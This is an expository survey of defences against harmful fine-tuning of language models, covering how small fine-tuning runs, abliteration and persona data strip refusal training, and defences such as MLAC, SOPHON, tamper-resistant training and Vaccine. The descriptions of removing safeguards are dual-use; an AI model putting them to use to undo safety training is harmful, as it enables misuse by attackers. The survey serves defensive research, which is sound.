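# Meta-learning and adversarial training as defences against harmful fine-tuning of language models

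## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and what a defence has to achieve

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released language model that makes it comply with harmful requests or regain dangerous knowledge. It needs little data and little money. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot prevent attempts at harmful fine-tuning and can only try to make them fail. In one family of defences, the defender simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model before release, measures how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. This technique combines two older ideas in machine learning, adversarial training and meta-learning.

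### Fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how probable it makes each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first set the weights by pretraining on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the starting weights $\theta$:

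$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the response the trainer wants. At each step, the optimiser takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The formula is the same whether $a_i$ is a refusal or instructions for making a weapon.

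Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less. It keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An attacker can use either method, so a defence has to withstand both.

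Refusal training works the same way. Developers typically combine supervised fine-tuning with preference-based methods (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on such comparisons without the second model. Whichever methods developers use, the learned tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, which any later training run can change.

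### Why a short training run is enough

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two models on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, passing over the set five times, and then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, the fine-tuning cost less than 20 US cents and raised the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five gradient steps, and fine-tuning on a hundred examples brought it to 80.0%. Harmless data had a smaller effect, with one pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, raising Llama's share to 16.1%.

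Refusal training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, which partly explains why fine-tuning can undo it. In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found this by comparing safety-trained models, token by token, with the same models before safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful prompts. When the researchers made the version without safety training start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a reply, and an attacker has little more than that to undo. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

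Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible view in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by examining the models' internal signals. After they fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, harmful answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Harmful prompts still raised the internal signal for refusal, but they now raised the signal for compliance more. They argue that pretraining supplies the harmful knowledge, refusal training only routes harmful requests towards a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts that routing in the last layers. The ease of restoring refusals supports this explanation. A few safety examples brought them back, and a fixed refusal-style opening cut harmful answers by 50% without changing the weights. LoRA delayed the loss of refusals when the fine-tuning set was small, but protected less as the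 set grew.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another explanation, the "elasticity" account, in which a disturbed model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour because there is far more pretraining data than safety data. This would explain the direction of the drift, but it hardly explains why six steps are enough, or why, in earlier work cited by *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), changing one particular 3% of the weights wrecked safety while changing a random 3% did almost nothing. The routing account fits those facts better. If it is right, refusal training leaves the dangerous ability intact behind a thin barrier, and a defender can either strengthen the barrier or target the ability itself.

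Removing safeguards has since become common. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hosting platform Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. That count is based on tags such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", so it includes models made by methods other than fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights directly to remove the model's ability to refuse, and WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) cites research that found more abliterated models on the platform than models whose safeguards were removed by other methods. The count is better evidence of demand for models without safeguards than of how people make them, and a defence that stopped only fine-tuning would leave a popular method available.

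### Who controls the training run

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights on its own servers and trains them on data that the customer uploads. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this threat model with one number, the share $p$ of the uploaded examples that is harmful. The customer chooses the data but does not control the training algorithm or its settings. A customer may have gathered harmful examples without noticing, though the survey also considers customers who want to get the provider into legal trouble. In experiments on Llama-2-7B that mixed harmful examples into a sentiment-classification task, harmfulness rose with $p$ while accuracy on the task barely changed, so a customer or provider who checked only task accuracy would not notice the problem.

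The provider can screen the upload, mix in safety examples, change the training algorithm, or repair the model afterwards. Recent defences for this setting, such as *Antibody* (2026), still assume that the provider fully controls the fine-tuning process. These measures help but don't fully protect the model. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Screening can also miss damaging data. Ten examples that gave the model an obedient persona, with no explicitly harmful content, passed every filter the researchers tried and produced a rate of 87.3%. Guo and colleagues report that harmless examples picked at random did about as much damage as those picked because they conflicted with safety training, so a provider cannot rely on removing a few outliers.

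Someone who holds open weights chooses the fine-tuning data, all of which may be harmful, as well as the learning rate, the number of steps, the method, and how often to try again. They can also switch off any external filter that came with the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and the developer can neither monitor them nor recall the copies. Researchers still assume some limit on this attacker, because otherwise no defence could be meaningful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. They reason that an attacker with a large fraction of the compute needed for pretraining could train a model without safeguards from the start. Wallace, Watkins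 and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, consider an attacker with far more resources, including technical expertise and a seven-figure budget in US dollars. A defence that withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning may do little against such an attacker.

Releasing a model's weights openly rules out most of the provider's options. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act: during alignment, during later fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning. The last two kinds need the cooperation of whoever runs the fine-tuning, which in this case is the attacker. Only defences that the developer builds into the weights before release are present in every copy. These defences also suit a fine-tuning service. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) notes that they require extra work from the provider only once, whereas the other kinds add work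 to every fine-tuning request.

### What the attacker needs and what the defender must keep

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make this laborious. Evaluating a defence therefore means asking how much work it adds, and for which attackers.

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. A model that agrees to everything but has forgotten its chemistry is little help to someone building a chemical weapon. Hossain and colleagues therefore define tampering as successful if the model complies with more unsafe prompts and largely keeps its general abilities. For each attack, they report the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than 10%. Even under that restriction, every model they tested was vulnerable to at least one highly effective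 attack. Without it, some attacked models scored as very harmful even though they may have lost the ability to give practical help.

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and generally capable, and a defence can prevent either. It can keep harmfulness low, so that after the attack the model still refuses harmful requests or still lacks the knowledge to answer them. Or it can make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, an approach known as self-destruction.

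Removing a model's refusals is also much easier than giving it new skills, as Wallace and colleagues found when they attacked OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0%, and could do so without lowering scores on general benchmarks. Making the model better at dangerous biology took specially collected data and training with a web browser, and the result still trailed OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one measure in the company's own biology tests. This is the best argument for defences that target knowledge. If the released model really lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it, which is harder than unlocking something already there, but the argument fails if the knowledge is only hidden.

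A defence also has to keep the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that overwriting the weights with noise would give strong tamper resistance but leave the model useless. They therefore balance two terms in training, a tamper-resistance loss measured on the attacked model and a retain loss that keeps the released model good at ordinary tasks. For fine-tuning services, Huang and colleagues add a requirement called stability, which means that a customer's legitimate task should train about as well with the defence as without it. This requirement also makes sense for open weights, since many people download them to adapt them. The defender wants to block harmful fine-tuning without impeding other fine-tuning, even though both update the same weights using the same formula.

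### Adversarial training and meta-learning

Adversarial training grew up around image classifiers, which a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels can fool. The trainer looks for the worst permitted change to each example and trains on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The input is $x$, the right answer is $y$, the loss is $L$, and $\delta$ is a change to the input no larger than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum the defender. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer takes a few gradient steps towards it. The protection is only as good as that search, and it may not extend to changes of another kind or size. Defences against harmful fine-tuning apply the same idea to changes in the weights, and the same concern applies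 to them. Casper and colleagues remark that existing methods each train against a narrow class of tampering attacks.

Meta-learning contributes a way to choose starting weights by what happens after further training. In its best-known form, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the trainer takes a trial gradient step of size $\alpha$ on each task $i$ and scores the starting point by the losses after those steps:

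$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

A toy case with a single weight $w$ and a step size of 1 shows how MAML differs from ordinary training. Task A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and task B has the much flatter loss $0.05(w+1)^2$. One step solves A from any starting point, while a step on B covers only a tenth of the distance to its solution at $-1$. Ordinary training on the sum of the losses converges to about 0.82, close to A's solution, because A's loss is steeper. MAML converges to $-1$. The loss on A is high there, but one step removes it, so only B affects the choice of starting point.

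MAML is meant to find a starting point from which learning is easy, but the defender wants one from which harmful fine-tuning is hard. Tamirisa and colleagues describe their defence as a search for a starting point far from optimal for several attackers, whereas the usual aim of meta-learning is to find one close to optimal on several tasks. In the toy case, the defender wants harmful fine-tuning to resemble learning task B from $w = 1$, where about a third of the distance remains after ten steps. Such a defence might fail if the attacker trains for longer or uses a larger step size. In the toy case, only half of one per cent of the distance remains after fifty steps, and a step size ten times larger covers the whole distance in one step.

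In 2023, Qi and colleagues named meta-learning as a promising direction, based on results with smaller models. Combining meta-learning with adversarial training gives an optimisation problem that contains a simulated attack.

### How researchers measure the result

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the attacked model answers harmfully:

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of test prompts with a harmful answer}}{\text{number of test prompts}}$$

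Another language model usually decides which answers are harmful. Both the judging model and the prompts vary between papers. Guo and colleagues use HEx-PHI, the set of 330 instructions from the 2023 experiments, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues use HarmBench, a collection built to test resistance to adversarial prompts. A harmful-answer rate of 40% in one paper and 60% in another may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

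A simple count also treats a vague, useless answer the same as a detailed one if the judge marks both as harmful. StrongREJECT instead scores each response from 0 to 1 by whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a higher score means the response is more useful to someone making a harmful request.

To measure a model's hazardous knowledge, rather than its willingness to answer harmful requests, researchers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous information itself. Guessing scores 25%, so a defender who has removed such knowledge wants the score to stay near 25% after the attack.

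A broken model also scores 25%, so general ability needs a separate test. MMLU covers 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version. Hossain and colleagues use 560 MMLU-Pro questions and checked that the score can serve as a proxy for other abilities. When tampering cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

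## Training through a simulated attack: the two-level objective and its gradient

A defender who trains against simulated attacks judges a model at two sets of weights: the ones the developer plans to release, and the ones an attacker would reach by fine-tuning them. Tamirisa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

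Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is a whole fine-tuning run that starts from the weights $\theta$ and returns new ones. The defender draws the run from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of simulated attacks, which may differ in data, learning rate or length, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attack has failed, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain loss, and the two coefficients $\lambda$ balance the two losses.

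The objective has two levels because $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the result of an optimisation. In the inner loop, the simulated attacker lowers its own loss, usually the prediction loss on harmful text. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts $\theta$, the attack's starting point. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the two losses need not be opposites. For example, the attacker can train on harmful answers while the defender measures whether the attacked model still prefers a refusal. The objective also averages over attacks, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum, so a model can score well on it and still have no protection against the worst attack.

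*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by the form of their loss and groups those that simulate an attack as "look-ahead defense". These defences differ mainly in the loss computed at the attacked weights, which determines whether the same formula keeps harmfulness low or makes the model self-destruct.

### One outer step

Each update of the original weights takes five operations:

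1. Copy the current weights $\theta$.
2. Draw an attack from $\mathcal{A}$ and run $K$ fine-tuning steps on the copy, which gives the sequence $\theta_0 = \theta, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$.
3. Measure $L_{\text{TR}}$ at $\theta_K$, on examples that the simulated attacker did not train on.
4. Work out how that loss would change if the original weights changed, then discard the copy.
5. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at $\theta$, add the two gradients in the chosen proportion, and move $\theta$ a short way against the sum.

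The defender repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times, normally with a new attack each time because $\theta$ has changed. Step 3 uses separate examples, a practice taken from meta-learning, because otherwise a model could pass the test by resisting only the examples in the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues reserve a fifth of their harmful data for this test.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, because the defender measures the loss at $\theta_K$ but can change only $\theta$, and $K$ steps of the simulated attacker's training separate the two.

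### The gradient through the attack

Suppose the simulated attacker uses plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ on a loss $L_{\text{att}}$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k)$$

Now shift $\theta_k$ by a small vector $\delta$. The gradient at the shifted point differs by about $H_k\delta$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives at $\theta_k$. The next weights therefore shift by $\delta - \alpha H_k \delta$, or $(I - \alpha H_k)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every attack step multiplies the shift by one more factor of this kind. By the chain rule, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the original weights is

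$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\, \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

This product is the meta-gradient, and *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives the same one for MAML. The last term on the right is the ordinary gradient at the attacked weights. It is multiplied by the factor for each attack step in turn, from the last step back to the first. Using an optimiser such as Adam in the attack, which rescales each gradient, changes the factors but not the structure of the product.

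Each factor measures how much of a change to the starting point remains after one attack step. Where the attacker's loss curves steeply upwards, gradient descent with a suitable step size moves different starting points towards the same low point, so the change soon disappears. Almost all of the change remains where the loss is nearly flat.

### What the exact gradient costs

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store, but the formula needs only the Hessian's product with a vector. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), which introduced MAML, computes this product with one additional backward pass through the network.

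Memory is a bigger obstacle. Going backwards through the attack requires the state of the model at every step. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) state that the peak memory of a naive implementation is proportional to the number of steps times the combined size of the activations, weights and optimiser state. For an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, the weights from 64 steps alone take about a terabyte. Tamirisa and colleagues trained their defence on eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, which have 640 gigabytes in total.

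Several methods reduce the memory needed to differentiate through the inner steps. *PERK* (2025), a method for reasoning over long texts, runs every inner step but keeps the records for only the last few, which makes the gradient less accurate. Kemaev and colleagues reorganise the differentiation and keep the gradient exact. This cut memory more than tenfold in their tests, but they considered it an open question whether this kind of training would work for networks with billions of parameters. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) saves a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them as needed. Storage then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the method can handle billions of parameters and thousands of steps. The version that uses the least memory would run a 64-step attack seven times for each gradient.

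So memory limits no longer prevent a defender from computing the exact meta-gradient, at least if the defender can do several times the computation at every outer step. It is less clear whether the exact gradient would be of much use. Engstrom and colleagues found that exact gradients through standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful, and they had to redesign the routines to make the gradients usable. A defender has less freedom to redesign a simulated attack, because a version with well-behaved gradients may no longer resemble anything an attacker would run.

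### The first-order approximation

The cheap alternative is to leave out all the factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K) \approx \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_K)$$

The defender runs the attack, takes an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original weights. This treats the attack as a fixed displacement $d$, so that $\theta_K = \theta + d$ and any change to $\theta$ changes $\theta_K$ by the same amount. Tamirisa and colleagues define their attack this way. The defender does not need to store earlier steps, so memory use stays close to that of normal fine-tuning. The defender must still run the attack, and that computation grows in proportion to $K$.

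In ordinary meta-learning, Finn and colleagues found that the approximation performed nearly as well as the exact gradient on MiniImagenet, a test of learning image categories from a few examples, and made network computation about 33% faster. Theoretical support is more mixed. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) identifies conditions under which the added error does not affect convergence, but *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias as irreducible.

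A single small attack step makes it possible to see what goes missing. Write $g_{\text{att}}$ and $g_{\text{TR}}$ for the gradients of the attacker's loss and the tamper-resistance loss at $\theta$. Then

$$L_{\text{TR}}(\theta - \alpha g_{\text{att}}) \approx L_{\text{TR}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_{\text{att}} \cdot g_{\text{TR}}$$

Besides lowering $L_{\text{TR}}$ directly, the defender gains by increasing the dot product, so that a step that helps the attacker also lowers the tamper-resistance loss. The derivative of the dot product has two parts, $H_{\text{TR}}\,g_{\text{att}}$ and $H_{\text{att}}\,g_{\text{TR}}$, and the first-order approximation keeps only the first. Nichol and colleagues show that in their setting, where both losses come from the same task, the two parts are equal on average, so the approximation keeps half of the effect.

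In a defence, the attacker's and defender's losses can differ, and the first-order gradient omits the term $H_{\text{att}}\,g_{\text{TR}}$, which describes how the attacker's step would change if the starting weights changed. A first-order defender therefore looks for weights that stay safe after the displacement $d$, with no guidance towards weights from which the attacker would take a different path. The next outer step simulates a new attack and updates $d$, but only after the weights have changed.

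### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, that do not interact. The attacker's loss has curvature 2 along $u$ and 0.01 along $v$, and the attacker takes 64 steps of size 0.1. Each step multiplies a change in $u$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$ and a change in $v$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.999$. The table also includes a direction of negative curvature, where the loss curves downward on both sides, like the top of a ridge.

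| Curvature | Factor for one step | Factor after 64 steps | First-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0000006 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.2 | about 117,000 | 1 |

Suppose the gradient at the attacked weights is 1 along both $u$ and $v$. The true meta-gradient is then 0.0000006 along $u$ and 0.94 along $v$, so the defender should change $v$ and leave $u$ alone. The first-order update changes both equally, which is 45 degrees away from the best direction. For a small step of given length, it lowers the loss after the attack by only 71% as much as a step in the best direction would. The update is less efficient when more of the gradient lies along steep directions. If the gradient is 10 along $u$ and 1 along $v$, the first-order update is 84 degrees off and achieves about a tenth of the possible reduction.

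The wasted change in $u$ can also do harm. The released model keeps it until an attack erases it, so it may reduce the model's ordinary ability without providing any protection. The retain loss can limit that damage, but it doesn't make the update any more effective against the attack.

Even the exact gradient accounts only for the simulated attack steps. It gives more weight to $v$ because 64 steps are too few to undo a change there, but after 6,400 steps the factor for $v$ would be 0.0017.

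Along the ridge, a tiny change in the starting point determines which side the attack descends. The defender has the most influence over the outcome there, but the exact gradient also becomes enormous, which is one way the infinite values that Engstrom and colleagues saw could arise. Setting the factor to 1 keeps the updates to a manageable size but gives up that influence. In real networks, unlike in this example, curvature changes along the attacker's path and the directions mix. For the general case, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a bound on the relative error. This bound grows with the step size and the length of the real attack.

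### The origin of the method: MLAC

The idea of using meta-learning to make a model hard to fine-tune goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). Chelsea Finn, lead author of the MAML paper, was a co-author. The paper's algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), tries to keep one harmful task unlearnable while a desired task continues to work. Despite the paper's title, MLAC is not a self-destruction defence as defined earlier.

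Henderson and colleagues set a demanding goal, which they call task blocking. An attacker with $n$ examples of the harmful task should do no better with the released model than with a randomly initialised one. They measure the advantage as

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ the attacker's dataset, $\theta^r$ a set of random weights, and $\mathcal{F}$ the fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try. Blocking succeeds if the difference, averaged over dataset sizes, is zero or less. The paper also defines a version for attackers who have plenty of data and want to save computation, but leaves its study to later work.

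MLAC divides the model into a shared body, which turns text into internal features, and a small output layer, or head, for each task. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains the body and a harmful-task head for $K$ steps. The algorithm measures the harmful task's loss after every step, on separate data, and updates the original body to reduce

$$\ell_{\text{desired}}(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{harmful}}(\theta_k)$$

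This is the general objective with the negative of the attacker's loss as the tamper-resistance loss. Averaging over all $K$ steps also covers an attacker who stops early. The algorithm also trains the attacker's initial head and learning rate to lower the attacker's loss, so the simulated attack becomes stronger as the defence does.

When a task has only two possible answers, the defender could appear to succeed by making the model reliably wrong, but an attacker could undo that by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the attacker's outputs before measuring the harmful loss.

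The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small model that classifies text rather than generating it, and a collection of professional biographies called Bias in Bios. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. With the original biographies, even a randomly initialised model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage for the defence to remove. The researchers made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their".

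The MLAC model was trained for 50,000 outer steps, then attacked with a search of 50 fine-tuning trials that varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. The attacker could tune these settings on the full evaluation set, a generous assumption, and the search was repeated six times. At every dataset size, the attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with random weights. Adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information about gender from the features but simulates no fine-tuning, gave no visible protection once the attacker trained the model. MLAC without its correction step and with $K = 0$ is the same as adversarial censoring, so the comparison is good evidence that simulating the attack matters. Sixteen inner steps were enough to keep the attacker's results near random in attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

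That last result is better evidence about attackers with little data than about attackers who train for longer, because going over the same few biographies again may teach a small classifier little. The experiment also covered only one blocked task, which the defender knew in advance and had data for. The model kept its ability to identify professions, but MLAC had trained on that task directly, and the researchers did not test whether users could still fine-tune the model for other purposes. They left larger models, related datasets and attacks with adapters (small added modules, such as LoRA) to future work.

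### SOPHON and image models

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The goal is to make fine-tuning on a restricted domain take at least as much effort as training from scratch. SOPHON alternates between an update against simulated attacks and an update that preserves performance on the original task. Each attack lasts 50 steps, with a randomly drawn learning rate and batch size. The default set-up runs for 800 rounds on three processors, for a total of about 120,000 attack steps, and uses the first-order approximation to reduce computation.

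Deng and colleagues also replace MLAC's loss. MLAC maximises the attacker's cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right answer), which is unstable because the gradient grows as the model gets worse. The replacement losses have gradients that shrink as the defence succeeds. One, inverse cross-entropy, is $-\log(1 - \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the model gives to the right label. Its gradient shrinks to zero as $\hat{y}$ does. Another pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all labels. It needs no labelled data, but it blocks every classification task on those images, including harmless ones.

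The researchers trained a classifier on ten easy image categories and tried to prevent it from being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has ten different categories. After 20 passes over the attacker's data, the defended model reached 10.4–15.2% accuracy, depending on the fine-tuning method, while random guessing gives 10%. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the undefended model reached up to 85.1%. The defence lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. For a diffusion model defended against fine-tuning to generate faces, the error fell from 0.990 to 0.705 after 20 passes, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The defended model's error was still falling when the experiment stopped, so the result shows a long delay but not how low the error would eventually have gone.

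*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) uses first-order meta-learning to protect images from misuse by open-weight diffusion models. To imitate a long attack, it adds a displacement from a longer run to the starting weights, then simulates a short attack from there.

### What carried over to language models

Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, to compare them with their own defence. They tried to block knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, then attacked each model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

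The language-model version of MLAC diverged under a range of settings until the researchers testing it capped the attacker's loss at the level of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Even with the cap, its results were uneven. In the biology experiment, the defended model's average WMDP biology score after the attacks was 50.6%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model, but its score on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% to 49.1%. The chemistry version resisted the attacks better, scoring 33.6% afterwards. The language-model version of SOPHON never produced a usable model. Its WMDP scores stayed near 25% after the attacks, but its MMLU scores were 23–27% before any attack, so it had lost its general knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge. The researchers who ran these tests were promoting a rival method, though they report tuning both MLAC and SOPHON extensively.

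The two-level loop carried over to language models, along with the retain loss, the varied set of attackers and the practice of measuring the loss throughout the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the reversed cross-entropy loss, which did not carry over. One likely reason is that a classifier's blocked task can be fairly separate from its desired one, whereas a language model uses much the same vocabulary, grammar and science to answer dangerous questions as harmless ones.

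Henderson and colleagues could aim for a pretrained model that gives an attacker no advantage over random weights. A language model that can still write and reason gives an attacker a large advantage whatever its safeguards, so Tamirisa and colleagues also had to settle for a more modest goal, which is to withstand a limited amount of fine-tuning.

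## Training against small perturbations and single attack steps

A simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps adds at least 64 training passes to every update the defender makes. The cheapest defences replace the whole attack with one small change to the model, chosen to do as much damage as any change of that size could. The change may apply to the weights or to the activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. Either way, the defender solves a version of the adversarial-training problem:

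$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; L(\theta, \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\rho$ is the greatest length it may have, and $L$ is the loss with the change in place. In several of these defences $L$ is the loss on refusals, so the worst change is the one that makes refusing least likely. Over a short enough distance the loss rises almost in a straight line, and the worst change therefore points along its gradient $g$:

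$$\delta^{*} = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad L(\theta, \delta^{*}) \approx L(\theta, 0) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

If $g$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the worst change is (0.06, 0.08) and the loss rises by about 0.5. Finding this change takes one extra pass through the network. Under the approximation on the right, the defender minimises the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient, so training favours weights around which the loss surface is flat.

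### Changing the activations

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, recorded a model's activations on the provider's safety examples before and after a customer's fine-tuning, and found that the activations drifted further when the customer's data contained more harmful examples. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a layer's weight matrix, the layer's output for an input $x$ shifts by $\Delta W x$, and a defender can simulate that shift without simulating the fine-tuning itself.

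Vaccine adds a perturbation to the output of every layer. A single limit $\rho$ applies to all layers together, so the layers where the refusal loss is most sensitive receive most of the change. The method needs harmful prompts with safe answers, but no harmful answers. It roughly doubles the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on Llama-2-7B, and takes about 0.1 GB more memory.

In the main experiment, the customer uploaded 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. The papers on these defences call the attack success rate the "harmful score" and measure it with a moderation model that labels the answers to unseen harmful prompts. Vaccine lowered this rate from 55.2% to 48.2%, while SST-2 accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the rate from 52.6%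 to 42.8%.

These gains are modest, and the starting point was poor. Even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the harmful prompts and the Vaccine model to 42.4%. Most of the gap between the models at 10% harmful data therefore existed without any attack, and at 20% the gap had shrunk to 3.4 points. The experiments still show that the direction of the perturbation matters. One gradient-based setting gave 49.0% harmful answers and 93.6% task accuracy, whereas random noise at a moderate strength gave 56.0% harmful answers and 73.8% task accuracy.

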